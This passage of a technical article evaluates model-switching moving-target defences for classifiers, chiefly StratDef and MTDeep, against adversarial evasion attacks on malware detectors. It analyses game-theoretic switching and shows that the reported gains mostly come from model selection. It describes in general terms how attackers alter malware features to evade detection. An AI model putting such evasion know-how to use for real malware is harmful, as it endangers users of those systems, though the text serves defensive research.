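# Testing defences that switch among machine-learning models against attackers who know the candidate models

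## What is a model-switching defence, and what does it claim to stop?

A model-switching defence protects a machine-learning classifier by keeping several trained models and changing which one classifies inputs, so that an attacker never faces one fixed target. It is a kind of moving-target defence, a computer security term for a system that keeps changing the parts of itself that an outsider can probe. Researchers have built such defences for image classifiers and malware detectors, and most of the direct evidence about them comes from the malware work. The attacks considered here change only the input, not the models.

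### An altered file

One type of Android malware detector turns each app into a list of features (the permissions it requests, the system functions it calls, the network addresses it contacts), with a 1 for each feature that is present and a 0 for each that is absent. A classifier trained on labelled lists then sorts new apps into malware and benign. In *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, Rashid and Such (2023) used 58,975 such features to describe each of 11,120 apps from DREBIN, a widely used collection of Android apps from 2010 to 2012.

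An attacker whose malicious app the detector catches wants to alter the app until the detector labels it benign, without breaking what the app does. Rashid and Such write this goal as three conditions. If $X$ is the original feature list, $X'$ the altered one, $O$ the detector and "check" a test of what the program does, then

$$\text{check}(X)=\text{check}(X'),\qquad O(X)=1,\qquad O(X')=0,$$

where 1 stands for malware and 0 for benign. An input that meets all three conditions is an adversarial example, and evasion is the act of getting one past the detector.

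The first condition makes malware harder for an attacker to alter than photographs. An attacker can change a pixel very slightly, but a program either contains a call to a system function or doesn't, and removing one may stop the malware from working. Adding features is usually safer. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016) allowed its attacker only to add entries to the manifest, the file in which an Android app declares its components and permissions, and the neural network still misclassified up to 85% of the malicious apps. A defender could strip out superfluous manifest entries before classification, so that figure may not apply to every detector. Rashid and Such alter the feature lists, not the programs themselves. Their "check" is a set of rules about which features an attacker may add or remove, which they describe as a lower bound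 on preserving function.

The attacker's method for finding a suitable input depends on their access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker knows the model's internals and can compute which changes to an input push the model towards the wrong label. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the answers. Grey-box access lies between the two, so a paper has to specify what the attacker knows. In Rashid and Such's work, the grey-box attacker has the defender's training data and knows the features, but not the models or their settings.

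An attacker without access to the model's internals can train a substitute model to imitate the target detector, attack the substitute with full access, and submit the resulting adversarial examples to the target. Success depends on transferability, the tendency of an input that fools one model to fool another. In a query attack, the attacker needs no substitute and instead alters the input step by step, checking the target's output until the label changes. The US standards institute NIST (2025) lists white-box evasion, black-box evasion and transferability separately in its taxonomy of attacks on predictive AI.

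These terms were developed for single models and become ambiguous when there are several. *DeepMTD* (Song, Yan and Tan, 2021) calls an attack white-box when the attacker knows the internals of a factory-made base model, although other models, retrained on the device, do the classifying. *MTDeep* (Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2017) assumes an adversary who knows the architectures of all the networks in the system and can compute an attack against each, but does not know which one will classify the next image. Such a pool-aware attacker knows the candidate pool, meaning all the models the defender considers using, but not which model will answer next. The active pool consists of the models the defender selects from the candidate pool, any of which can answer a query.

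### From moving networks to moving models

The moving-target idea came to machine learning from network security. *Toward Proactive, Adaptive Defense* (Cho, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) traces its roots to fault-tolerance research of the 1970s, including n-version programming, in which several versions of a program do the same job. A recognised research field formed after 2009, when the US government's programme for networking and information technology research took up the concept. The field assumes that nobody can build a perfectly secure system, so the defender tries to disrupt the attacker's reconnaissance. For example, when a server changes its network address, an attacker's earlier scan becomes useless. The aim is unchanged in *Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks* (2025), which describes denying adversaries a stable attack surface, with each reconfiguration in effect resetting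 what they have learned.

Designers of these defences have three decisions to make, and each has a counterpart for classifiers.

- **What to move.** In a network this might be addresses, port numbers or operating systems. In a model-switching defence it is the model behind the answer.
- **How to move.** Cho and colleagues distinguish shuffling (rearranging a system's settings), diversity (different implementations of the same function) and redundancy (spare copies). A model-switching defence leans on diversity, since a swap between near-identical models changes little. It also needs a switching strategy, the probabilities with which the models of the active pool are chosen.
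- **When to move.** A network can move on a schedule, on an alert, or on both. A classifier can draw a new model for every query, a pace at which most networks would struggle to keep their services running.

Two features of the original idea carry over badly to models. Cho and colleagues want so many possible settings that an attacker cannot try them all, but MTDeep had only three networks for handwritten digits and six for ImageNet photographs. Changing a network address makes the old address useless, whereas a new model trained for the same task may well make the same mistakes as the old one.

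Researchers began applying moving target defence to machine learning before deep networks became the usual target. Colbaugh and Glass (2013), in *Moving target defense for adaptive adversaries*, applied it to classifiers that separate innocent from malicious activity and that opponents try to reverse-engineer. *Predictive Moving Target Defense* combined game theory with machine learning to limit how much adversaries can learn about a defence. Later tests concentrate on systems from 2017 to 2022.

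### When the same input gets a different answer

In their 2023 evaluation, Rashid and Such classify multi-model defences by what can happen when someone submits the same input twice. Having several models does not by itself make a defence a moving target.

A static ensemble gives the same answer both times. Voting is the standard example: every model classifies the input, and either the majority label wins or, under veto voting, a single "malware" verdict decides the matter. A dynamic defence may give a different answer the second time, because it can draw a different model for each query. A hybrid defence repeats its answer until some condition, such as an exhausted query budget, triggers a change of models. (Cho and colleagues use "hybrid" differently, for a defence that moves both on a timetable and in response to alerts.)

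A switching strategy is mixed if more than one model has a chance of answering, and pure if one model always answers. A defence designed to switch models can still use a pure strategy, in which case the attacker faces a single fixed model, however many others the defender has.

Four systems recur in this literature, two dynamic and two hybrid. MTDeep, a dynamic system, picks one neural network at random for each image, with probabilities set by a game-theoretic model of the defender, the legitimate users and the attacker. Sengupta and colleagues wanted networks that no single attack would fool at the same time, and for the digit task they combined three different architectures.

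Rashid and Such (2022) built StratDef, which is also dynamic, for malware detection. Its candidate pool mixes decision trees, random forests, support vector machines and neural networks, some already hardened against attack. StratDef sets both the active pool and the switching strategy based on an estimate of how hostile the environment is.

fMTD, the first of the hybrid pair, comes from Song, Yan and Tan (2019), in *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples*, who designed it for devices such as driver-assistance cameras and later renamed it DeepMTD; the device makes randomly perturbed copies of the factory model, retrains them, and replaces them with new ones when it has computing time to spare. All the copies classify each input, the majority label becomes the output, and strong disagreement among them marks the input as a suspected attack.

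*Morphence* (Amich and Eshete, 2021) also derives a pool of models from one base model, but it retrains each copy on differently transformed data and trains some copies on adversarial examples. It returns the most confident prediction from the pool, and replaces the pool with a new one after a set number of queries.

Between replacements, DeepMTD is a voting ensemble and Morphence follows a fixed rule, so an attacker who resubmits an input before the next replacement should get the same result.

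### Two claims

All four designs rest on the claim that an attacker cannot learn to fool a model that keeps changing. Amich and Eshete argue that an attacker can query a fixed model until they learn how to fool it, and that an input that has worked once will keep working. Song and colleagues add that, because every car leaves the factory with the same model, an attacker can buy one car, extract and study its model, and then attack all the others.

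How much the attacker really fails to learn differs from system to system. Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography, holds that a system should stay secure when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. In DeepMTD the retrained models on each device play the part of the key. In MTDeep the key is only the draw, and Sengupta and colleagues concede that an attacker who observes the system long enough can infer the probabilities behind it. Song and colleagues therefore call MTDeep "a weak form of MTD": with three to six known models, an attacker may find one input that misleads them all. They had a rival design to promote, but the arithmetic supports them. If $p_F$ is the probability that model $F$ answers, and the draw does not depend on the input, the chance that an altered input $x'$ evades the defence on a single submission is

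$$P(x') = \sum_{F} p_F \cdot \mathbf{1}[F \text{ misclassifies } x'],$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if $F$ gets $x'$ wrong and 0 otherwise. With three equally likely models, an input that fools one of them succeeds a third of the time. An input that fools all three succeeds every time, and no choice of probabilities can help.

Against a pool-aware attacker, most of the weight thus falls on a different claim: that an input made for one model fails on the next. Sengupta and colleagues turn it into a number, which they call differential immunity. For an attack $u$, let $M_u$ be the percentage of test images on which it fools the network it hurts most, and $m_u$ the percentage on which it fools the network it hurts least. Slightly rearranged, their definition is

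$$\delta = \min_{u}\left(1-\frac{m_u}{M_u+1}\right).$$

The value is close to 1 if every attack that badly fools one network barely affects some other network, and close to 0 if some attack fools all of them heavily and equally. For the three digit-recognition networks it is about 0.29, because an attack computed on the convolutional network fooled that network on 88% of the images and the other two on about 64%. Sengupta and colleagues describe the immunity they achieved as weak.

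Even a high score would be only limited evidence that the defence works, because one resistant network is enough to raise it, even if the attack fools all the others. The formula also includes only attacks computed against a single network, whereas an attacker who knows the pool can optimise the input against all the models together.

DeepMTD's evidence for low transferability is weaker in the 2021 version than in the 2019 paper. Inputs made for the base model misled newly trained models with a probability of 7% to 17% in the 2019 paper, and 7% to 52% in the 2021 version.

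The two claims can fail separately. If the models shared no weaknesses, the defender could publish all of them and still weaken most attacks. Hiding which model is drawn helps very little when the models make the same mistakes.

### Two uses of "adaptive"

Researchers in this field call both attackers and defences "adaptive". An adaptive defence changes its models or its switching strategy as its estimate of the threat changes. StratDef does this, and any network defence that changes in response to an alarm is adaptive in a looser sense. *SAGE* (2025), on intrusion detection, selects a defence for each input.

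An adaptive attack is designed against the particular defence under test by someone who knows how that defence works. Song and colleagues use the term in this sense when they object that static defences ignore adaptive attackers. In their tests, such attackers subverted a static ensemble with a probability of 50% to 57%. *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* (2026), which concerns power grids, also describes the attacker as adaptive, meaning one who exploits repetition in the operator's choice of defence.

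A defence that adapts to its surroundings has not necessarily been tested against an adaptive attack. In the original StratDef experiments, the best-informed attackers had the training data and the features but did not know the constituent models, so none of them was pool-aware. The 2023 evaluation by Rashid and Such came closer to testing a pool-aware attacker. Its strongest transfer attack keeps only inputs that fool most of a varied set of substitute models, in case the target is switching, but the attacker still has to guess what the pool contains.

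## How does a threat-aware defence choose and switch its models?

In StratDef, Rashid and Such's design, nearly all the choices are made before the system goes into service. The defender trains a set of models, simulates attacks of different strengths on them, selects models for each strength and calculates how often to use each one. These probabilities form a table with one column per threat level. A threat level combines a type of attacker with an attack intensity, $\alpha$, which is the share of all queries that are adversarial. In service, the system looks up the column for the current threat level and draws a model for each query according to its probabilities.

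The defender has to supply the threat level, for instance from threat intelligence, because StratDef does not measure it. If the defender supplies none, StratDef uses the column for the strongest attacker at the highest intensity.

### Building, scoring and selecting

The candidate pool starts with four undefended models: a decision tree, a random forest (many decision trees whose outputs are combined), a support vector machine and a small neural network. Rashid and Such then add defended versions. Some use adversarial training, which adds correctly labelled adversarial examples to the training data. For the DREBIN apps, they added at most about 280 such examples to some 7,100 ordinary ones. Other versions use random feature nullification, which blanks out randomly chosen features, or defensive distillation, which trains a neural network on another network's outputs. The pool also includes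 SecSVM, a support vector machine designed to spread its weight over many features.

To simulate the threat levels, the defender generates its own attacks. It trains four undefended substitute models on the same data, attacks each with whichever of eleven published methods suit it, and undoes any change likely to break the program. It keeps the examples that still fool the substitute, which numbered 4,608 for DREBIN and 5,640 for SLEIPNIR, a dataset of Windows programs. The defender then mixes these with ordinary samples, raising the adversarial share from zero to 100% in steps of ten points, which gives eleven test sets for each type of attacker.

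Every candidate model $F$ then gets a score on every test set:

$$S_F = \text{ACC} + \text{F1} + \text{AUC} - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}.$$

ACC is accuracy. F1 combines the share of "malware" verdicts that are right with the share of malware the model catches. AUC is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen malicious program as more suspicious than a randomly chosen benign one. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of benign programs the model flags, and FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of malware it misses. A perfect model would score 3. When every sample is adversarial, there are no benign programs, so AUC and FPR are undefined, and Rashid and Such substitute each metric's average over the other intensities.

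The formula counts each mistake several times, because any mistake lowers accuracy and F1 and also raises either the false negative rate (for missed malware) or the false positive rate (for a false alarm). The design does not depend on these particular weights, so a defender who worries most about false alarms could penalise them more heavily.

Rashid and Such try two ways of selecting models from the scores. "Best" takes the $k$ highest-scoring models at each attack intensity, with $k=5$ in their experiments. "Variety" takes the highest-scoring model of each family, so all four families are included. Variety is meant to reduce transferability, since models of one family are likely to share weaknesses. Best does not require different families, and against the strongest attacker on DREBIN, with every query adversarial, its five models were two decision trees and three random forests. The configurations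 that used Variety performed better, but only marginally on average.

The defence then combines its selections from all eleven intensities into one set for each type of attacker. For Best on DREBIN, against the strongest attacker, this set held nine models. They aren't all in the active pool at once, because the switching strategy can give a model zero probability at some intensities.

### Three ways of setting the probabilities

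A uniform strategy gives each of the nine models the same chance of answering a query. Rashid and Such include it only as a baseline.

The ranked strategy uses the scores. At each intensity, the lowest-scoring of the selected models gets rank 1, the next gets rank 2, and so on. If $r_F$ is the rank of model $F$, its probability of answering is

$$p_F = \frac{r_F}{\sum_G r_G},$$

where the sum runs over all models selected at that intensity. With five models the ranks add up to 15, so the probabilities from best to worst are 5/15, 4/15, 3/15, 2/15 and 1/15, or roughly 33%, 27%, 20%, 13% and 7%. When $\alpha=0$ the rule doesn't apply, and the model with the highest clean accuracy answers everything.

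The remaining option is to calculate the probabilities by solving a game between the defender and the users. The table shows what each method produced for the nine DREBIN models.

| Model | Uniform | Ranked, α = 0.1 | Ranked, α = 1 | Game, α = 0.1 | Game, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, adversarially trained | 1/9 | 0 | 5/15 | 0 | 68/69 |
| Random forest, adversarially trained | 1/9 | 5/15 | 4/15 | 1 | 0 |
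| Decision tree, feature nullification | 1/9 | 0 | 3/15 | 0 | 1/69 |
| Random forest, feature nullification | 1/9 | 3/15 | 2/15 | 0 | 0 |
| Random forest, undefended | 1/9 | 4/15 | 1/15 | 0 | 0 |
| SecSVM, adversarially trained | 1/9 | 2/15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neural network, feature nullification | 1/9 | 1/15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Decision tree, lightly adversarially trained | 1/9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Support vector machine, undefended | 1/9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

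The ranked columns show the defence adapting, since the decision tree that leads at full intensity was not in the top five when a tenth of the queries were adversarial. However, the ranks ignore how far apart the models score. The top two split their queries 5 to 4 whether they score almost the same or one is far ahead, and the weakest of the five still answers one query in fifteen.

The uniform baseline ignores the scores and also draws on models that the ranked strategy would exclude at that intensity. One is the undefended support vector machine, whose accuracy on DREBIN fell to 2% at the highest threat level. Rashid and Such take the poor results of uniform switching as evidence that the probabilities matter, but some of the difference must come from these weaker models.

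### A game in which the attacker sees the odds

The game is a Bayesian Stackelberg game. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy, and a follower observes it and chooses the best reply. "Bayesian" means that the leader is unsure what type of follower it faces. *Playing Games for Security* (Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues, 2008) illustrates the setting with a guard who cannot patrol every area at once. A robber can watch the patrols and learn how often the guard visits each area, but not where the guard will go next. Committing first can help the leader. In the paper's numerical example, the leader's payoff is 2 when both sides choose at the same time, but 3.5 when the leader openly commits to a coin toss between two actions, because the follower then prefers a different reply.

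In a model-switching defence the defender leads, and the follower is either a legitimate user or an attacker. Let $x_F$ be the probability that model $F$ answers, $c_F$ its clean accuracy in per cent, and $e_{F,u}$ the attacker's payoff, on a scale from 0 to 100, for using attack $u$ against it. The defender looks for the probabilities that give

$$\max_x\;\Big[(1-\alpha)\sum_F x_F\,c_F \;+\; \alpha\,\min_u \sum_F x_F\,(100-e_{F,u})\Big].$$

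The minimum is there because the attacker knows $x$ and picks the attack that does the most harm to that mixture. *A Factored MDP Approach To Moving Target Defense With Dynamic Threat Modeling* (2024) describes this as the prevailing solution concept for such security games. Under this concept, the defender knows both sides' payoffs and expects the attacker to learn the probabilities and respond optimally.

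Finding the best strategy can take a lot of computation. Paruchuri and colleagues published a faster exact solver, which Rashid and Such cite as suitable for StratDef, but the general problem remains hard. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-determinant Strategy for Moving Target Defense*, still describe computation as an obstacle when there are many targets. They propose a type of strategy that takes less computation and whose best possible performance matches that of the Stackelberg solution. StratDef has nine models and calculates its strategy in advance, so the amount of computation should matter little.

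### The payoff matrix in MTDeep

MTDeep, the earlier image-classification system, has the simpler payoff matrix. Sengupta and colleagues computed one attack on each of their three digit-recognition networks and measured how often it fooled every network. These fooling rates, in per cent of test images, are the attacker's payoffs:

| Network that answers | Attack on the convolutional network | Attack on the multilayer perceptron | Attack on the recurrent network |
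|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 88.4 | 52.5 | 25.4 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 63.6 | 98.0 | 61.9 |
| Recurrent | 64.3 | 75.9 | 90.4 |

The defender's payoff is its accuracy under attack, which is 100 minus the fooling rate. In a 2019 poster, Sengupta and colleagues call the game constant-sum. That is true of this matrix, but not of the game with a legitimate user, because both sides gain from a correct answer.

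If every user is an attacker, the solution is to let the convolutional network answer 27.4% of the time, the multilayer perceptron 6.1% and the recurrent network 66.5%. Multiplying these probabilities by the columns of the matrix shows that each of the three attacks then fools the system on about 71% of the images, so an attacker who knows the probabilities has no reason to prefer one attack over another. The attack made for the best single network would fool it on 88.4% of the images. Switching uniformly would reduce this to about 75.5%, so most of the improvement comes from switching at all, and optimising the probabilities adds less than five points.

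Uniform switching can also be worse than not switching. Sengupta and colleagues repeated the test with adversarially trained networks and added a stronger attack, which fooled the convolutional network on 20% of the images, the perceptron on 10% and the recurrent network on 40%. A defence that chooses the three networks equally often is fooled by that attack on 23.3% of images, whereas the convolutional network alone is fooled on at most 20% by any attack in the matrix. Solving the game with the published rates gives a strategy that uses the convolutional network about 60% of the time, the perceptron about 40% and the recurrent network never, and is fooled on about 16% of images in the worst case. Those percentages are uncertain because Sengupta and colleagues measured the stronger attack on only 20 images.

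They also claim that MTDeep is always at least as secure as any of its networks, since in the worst case the solver would select just one of them. When all users are attackers, this follows mathematically, but only for the attacks in the matrix.

### What StratDef puts in the matrix

Rashid and Such keep the structure of the game but change the numbers in its matrix. Each column stands for one attack method applied to one substitute model, giving up to 22 pairs. They object that an evasion rate doesn't show how many adversarial examples an attack can produce. Some methods produce very few usable malware examples because many of the possible changes would break the program.

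Their replacement is the normalised evasion rate. Let $\Omega_{\tau,S}$ be the set of examples that attack method $\tau$ produced on substitute $S$, and let $\varepsilon_F$ be the share of that set which evades model $F$. Then

$$R_{\tau,S,F} \;=\; \text{the product } |\Omega_{\tau,S}|\times \varepsilon_F,\ \text{rescaled to run from 0 to 100}.$$

The attacker receives $R$ and the defender receives $100-R$. The product is the number of examples that evaded the model. Suppose one method makes 50 examples, of which 90% evade, and another makes 1,000, of which 30% evade. The counts are 45 and 300. If 300 is the largest count and is scaled to 100, the method with the higher evasion rate gets only 15.

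That is a reasonable measure of how much an attack method can produce, but a poor guide to whether one altered program will get through, because an example from the smaller set is three times as likely to do so. It also changes what the solution means. Both parts of the objective in MTDeep's game are accuracies, so the result is an expected accuracy. StratDef's solver adds a clean accuracy to a rescaled count, so the result does not predict how many attacks the defence will stop.

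### When switching has a price

Roy, Chhabra and colleagues (2019), in *A Moving Target Defense against Adversarial Machine Learning*, make the harsher assumption that every algorithm has a matching attack that cuts its accuracy to zero. The defender announces the probabilities, and the attacker, who also knows which algorithm has been running so far, chooses one of these attacks.

An algorithm keeps some of its accuracy when the attack was made for a different one. Roy and colleagues write the share it keeps as $\tau$ and call it transferability, although a higher value means that attacks transfer less well. They also charge the defender a cost $C$ for every change of algorithm. If $a_j$ is the normal accuracy of algorithm $j$, $\pi_j$ its probability, $i$ the algorithm that the attacker targets and algorithm 1 the one already in use, then in the simplest version, where $\tau$ is the same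 for every pair, the defender's payoff is

$$U = \tau \sum_{j\neq i} \pi_j a_j \;-\; C\,(1-\pi_1).$$

The attacker targets the algorithm that contributes most to the defender's accuracy, measured by $\pi_j a_j$. With three algorithms of similar accuracy and free switching, the defender's best reply is to make these contributions equal, so the most accurate algorithm answers slightly less often than the others. The three digit classifiers that Roy and colleagues trained, with accuracies of 89.8%, 91.6% and 98.9%, would answer about 35%, 34% and 31% of the time.

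If the switching penalty $C$ is at least as large as the accuracy that any other algorithm would keep under attack, the defender's best strategy is to keep the same algorithm, even though the attacker then brings accuracy down to zero. When the penalty was small, the defence reached an accuracy of up to about 50% in Roy and colleagues' simulations and on the digits. Adding more algorithms brought diminishing returns. They also simulated attackers who misjudge probabilities, as people tend to, and in most settings these attackers did less damage than fully rational ones.

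StratDef's game includes no penalty for switching models. The defence keeps in memory every model that has a non-zero probability of being chosen and runs only one per query, so it took about as long to answer as a single model.

The designs therefore give the attacker different amounts of knowledge:

| Design | What the attacker knows | Attacks in the game |
|---|---|---|
| MTDeep | All the networks' architectures, and the probabilities after watching the system | One computed on each network in the pool |
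| Roy and colleagues | The algorithms, the announced probabilities and the algorithm in use so far | One per algorithm, assumed to cut its accuracy to zero |
| StratDef, in the game | The probabilities | Attacks computed on four undefended substitutes |
| StratDef, in the main experiments | The training data and the features | The same kind of attacks |

### Why the game can stop the movement

The solver maximises an expected payoff that includes no separate reward for unpredictability. When there are no attackers, the most accurate model should answer every query, because any mixture would lower accuracy. Using a single model can also be best under attack. Suppose two attacks fool model A on 20% and 10% of inputs, and model B on 30% and 15%. If A is also at least as accurate on clean inputs, sending any query to B makes the defence worse, so the solution is a pure strategy that always uses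 A. Mixing helps only if the attack that does the most damage to one model is less effective against another.

The solutions for DREBIN against the strongest attacker were mostly pure or close to it. Up to an intensity of 0.2, one random forest answered every query. At 0.3 and 0.4, that forest and a decision tree split the queries almost equally. From 0.5 upwards, another decision tree answered 68 of every 69 queries. This last strategy is technically mixed, but an attacker would hardly notice the switching. Even an equal split may change little if the models are similar. For the Windows programs, against a medium-strength attacker, the solver divided the queries equally between two random forests that differed only in how much adversarial training they had received.

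The attacks included in each matrix probably explain much of this. In MTDeep, every network faces an attack computed on that network that succeeds at least 88% of the time, so no network is safe to use alone. StratDef's matrix contains attacks on undefended substitutes, so a hardened decision tree is never tested against an attack designed for it and can look like the best choice against nearly every attack.

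Rashid and Such acknowledge that using fewer models makes it easier for an attacker to profile the defence. This matters because the game's list of attacks is incomplete. An attacker who discovers that one decision tree handles nearly every query can build an attack for that tree, and the game's solution does not account for such an attack. Within the game itself, profiling should make no difference, since the attacker already knows the probabilities.

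Each extra model raises the chance that a vulnerable one answers. Rashid and Such describe this as a trade-off and conclude that using more models helps only if they are diverse. In their experiments, the game-based configurations did slightly better than the ranked ones, which used more models. But the attackers in those experiments did not know the constituent models, so the comparison shows the harm from exposing weak models but not the risk of relying on a single model. Rashid and Such suggest that future work could adapt the optimiser to produce fewer pure strategies. Guaranteeing every model a minimum share of queries would do that, but it would send some queries to models that the solver had rejected.

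## What do "threat level" and "attack intensity" measure?

StratDef chooses its models according to the threat level, and Rashid and Such also report its results by threat level. The threat level combines two separate measurements, the attacker profile and the attack intensity. The attacker profile depends mainly on how many adversarial examples an attack method got past a set of models. The attack intensity, α, is the share of queries that are adversarial. Neither measures how much the attacker knows about the defence or how much work went into each altered program.

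### Five attackers and eleven mixtures

Rashid and Such tested StratDef on Android and Windows programs. For Android, they used all 5,560 malicious apps in the DREBIN dataset and, to balance the classes, 5,560 of its 123,453 benign ones. For Windows, they used 19,696 malicious and 19,696 benign programs from SLEIPNIR. The simulated attacker could only add features to Windows programs, but on Android it could add most kinds of feature and remove some, including network addresses and suspicious system calls.

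The attacks on the four undefended substitutes produced one set of adversarial examples per dataset, grouped by attack method and substitute. Rashid and Such divided these groups among five attacker profiles. Three of the profiles depend on the normalised evasion rate $R$, the number of successful examples rescaled to a range of 0 to 100.

| Profile | Groups of examples it receives | How it draws from them |
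|---|---|---|
| Weak | $R$ of 40 or less | At random |
| Medium | $R$ between 40 and 80 | At random |
| Strong | $R$ of 80 or more | Favouring the more evasive |
| Random | Any | At random |
| Universal | Only universal perturbations | At random |

A universal perturbation is one fixed set of changes that fools a model on many different inputs. For the weak attacker, $R$ counts successes against the substitute model used to compute the attack. For the medium and strong attackers, it also counts successes against the models the defender selected.

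Each profile supplies the adversarial inputs for its eleven test sets, and the remaining inputs are half benign programs and half ordinary malware. The peak threat level is the strong attacker at α = 1, where every input is adversarial. Earlier studies had also varied the attacker's abilities, and Rashid and Such wanted to show how the defence behaves across the whole range of conditions.

### A weak attacker can do more damage than a medium one

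Because $R$ is a count, an attack method that produces many examples, most of which fail, can score higher than a more reliable method that produces few. The "strong" attacker can then have examples that usually fail, while the "weak" attacker's usually succeed.

Something like this seems to have happened in the experiments. The table gives percentage accuracy on DREBIN at α = 1, taken from the appendix to Rashid and Such. Each of the two adversarially trained models had about 111 adversarial examples added to its training data.

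| Model or defence | Weak attacker | Medium attacker | Strong attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, undefended | 23 | 2 | 2 |
| Decision tree, undefended | 31 | 49 | 34 |
| Decision tree, adversarially trained | 63 | 72 | 53 |
| Random forest, adversarially trained | 81 | 59 | 33 |
| StratDef, "Best" models, game-based | 64 | 72 | 52 |
| StratDef, "Variety" models, ranked | 79 | 64 | 41 |

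The weak attacker fooled both decision trees more often than the medium attacker did. Against the random forest, attackers with stronger labels succeeded more often, as expected. A defender told that the threat has fallen from medium to weak therefore can't assume that fewer attacks will get through.

The game-based strategy scored 64% against the weak attacker, although the random forest, one of the defender's own candidate models, scored 81% alone. The solver had sent nearly all the queries to the decision tree. A likely reason is that the solver works with normalised evasion rates, while the table reports accuracy.

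The universal attacker posed little threat to any StratDef configuration. Accuracy fell below about 30% only for the undefended and weakly defended neural networks and support vector machines.

### What switching added

On DREBIN, StratDef's best configuration classified 52.6% of inputs correctly at the peak threat level, so 47.4% of the strong attacker's examples evaded it. The same configuration had the highest average over the eleven intensities, 72.7%. The paper's main text gives 52.4% for the peak, but that figure belongs to a different configuration. Majority voting over the same selections of models reached at most 30.9%. On SLEIPNIR, the Windows dataset, StratDef scored up to 100% at the peak and up to 96.2% on average. Rashid and Such attribute these better results to the attacker's narrower choice of changes. Single models with strong adversarial training also exceeded 90% on SLEIPNIR.

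The abstract describes StratDef as outperforming the adversarially trained models. Against the strong attacker on DREBIN, the appendix gives a less favourable picture. All figures in this table are accuracies in per cent:

| Model or defence | α = 0 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.4 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | Average of all eleven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, adversarially trained | 97.2 | 84.9 | 78.4 | 71.8 | 67.1 | 33.8 | 66.4 |
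| Decision tree, adversarially trained | 90.3 | 83.1 | 78.3 | 75.2 | 72.8 | 52.6 | 71.4 |
| StratDef, Variety, game-based | 97.2 | 84.9 | 78.3 | 75.2 | 72.8 | 52.6 | 72.7 |
| StratDef, Best, game-based | 97.2 | 84.9 | 75.9 | 69.5 | 72.8 | 52.4 | 71.9 |
| StratDef, Best, ranked | 97.2 | 82.8 | 77.6 | 71.1 | 66.9 | 39.2 | 66.8 |
| Majority voting, Best | 96.8 | 83.4 | 76.8 | 69.3 | 64.0 | 28.7 | 63.3 |

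(This forest had about 278 adversarial training examples, more than the one in the previous table. The tree is the same.)

The most successful configuration's accuracy, F1 and AUC scores exactly match the forest's up to α = 0.2 and the decision tree's from 0.3 onwards. Evidently it used one model at a time and switched once, when the intensity rose. At the peak it did as well as the tree alone. On average it did 1.3 points better than the tree, and the whole gain came from the three lowest intensities, where the forest is more accurate on ordinary programs.

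Drawing between models within one threat level lowered accuracy. The other game-based configuration split its queries between the forest and a different decision tree at α = 0.3 and 0.4. Its accuracy was below that of the best single model in the table by 2.5 points at 0.3 and 5.7 points at 0.4. The ranked strategy, which draws among several models whenever α is above zero, was more than 13 points below the tree at the peak.

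It could hardly have been otherwise. If model $F$ answers with probability $p_F$ and classifies a share $A_F$ of a fixed test set correctly, the expected accuracy of the whole defence on that set is

$$A = \sum_F p_F A_F \;\le\; \max_F A_F .$$

A weighted average can't exceed its largest term, and the published figures closely match weighted averages of the individual models' scores. At the peak, the game-based strategy with the "Best" models sends 68 of 69 queries to the adversarially trained tree, which scores 52.6%, and one to a tree that scores 37.3%. The weighted average is 52.4%, the same figure Rashid and Such measured. For the ranked strategy, the same calculation gives 39.3%, against a measured 39.2%.

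In the Stackelberg game, mixing models can help the defender because the attacker has to choose one attack, which may work badly against some of the models. The experiment doesn't include this choice, since the adversarial examples are the same whatever strategy the defender uses, and each counts equally. Random switching can therefore match the best single model on this test but beat it only by luck. Its possible advantage is that it could make the defence harder to learn, which Rashid and Such examined in a separate black-box test.

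The comparison with voting has a similar weakness. Choosing uniformly among the nine "Best" models gave 28.6% at the peak, and letting the same nine vote gave 28.7%. StratDef therefore beat voting by giving the weaker models little or no part in the decision. In their introduction, Rashid and Such claim that StratDef can raise accuracy by more than 50% in the most adverse conditions, but few comparisons show a gain that large. On DREBIN at the peak, only the undefended support vector machine, at 1.8%, trailed StratDef by that much.

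Rashid and Such concede that StratDef sometimes performs about as well as an adversarially trained model, but argue that it has the advantage of choosing the model for the defender. That has some value because the right choice is hard to guess. The best tree had about 111 adversarial examples in its training data, while a tree with about 278 scored only 42.8% at the peak. No other single model exceeded 50%. A method that reliably picked the best model would be useful even if it never switched, but it would be a model-selection method, and the defender could then deploy the chosen model by itself.

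### Intensity as a mixing weight

Attack intensity sounds like a measure of how hard the attacker is trying. In the experiments it is only the recipe for a test set. If $R_{\text{acc}}$ is the defence's accuracy on adversarial examples and $C$ its clean accuracy, then

$$\text{accuracy}(\alpha) = \alpha\,R_{\text{acc}} + (1-\alpha)\,C .$$

For a fixed model and a fixed supply of examples, raising α lowers accuracy linearly from $C$ to $R_{\text{acc}}$ without making any individual example harder to detect. The adversarially trained tree stays within about one and a half points of such a line at every intensity. Some deviation is expected because each test set contains a different draw of examples, weighted towards the more evasive ones.

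The average over the eleven evenly spaced intensities adds very little information. On a straight line it is simply the midpoint,

$$\text{average} = \frac{R_{\text{acc}} + C}{2}.$$

The tree's two end points are 90.3% and 52.6%, and their midpoint, 71.45%, is close to the reported average of 71.4%. StratDef's headline figures are 52.6% and 72.7%. If 72.7% were also a midpoint, StratDef's clean accuracy would be 92.8%, but the appendix gives 97.2%. The figures differ because StratDef's strategy changes with α, so the 97.2% comes from the forest and the 52.6% from the tree, and no single model in the table achieved both.

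The formula also explains where the change should come. The forest is 6.9 points better than the tree on ordinary inputs and 18.8 points worse on the strong attacker's examples. The two are equally accurate when

$$\alpha = \frac{6.9}{6.9+18.8} \approx 0.27,$$

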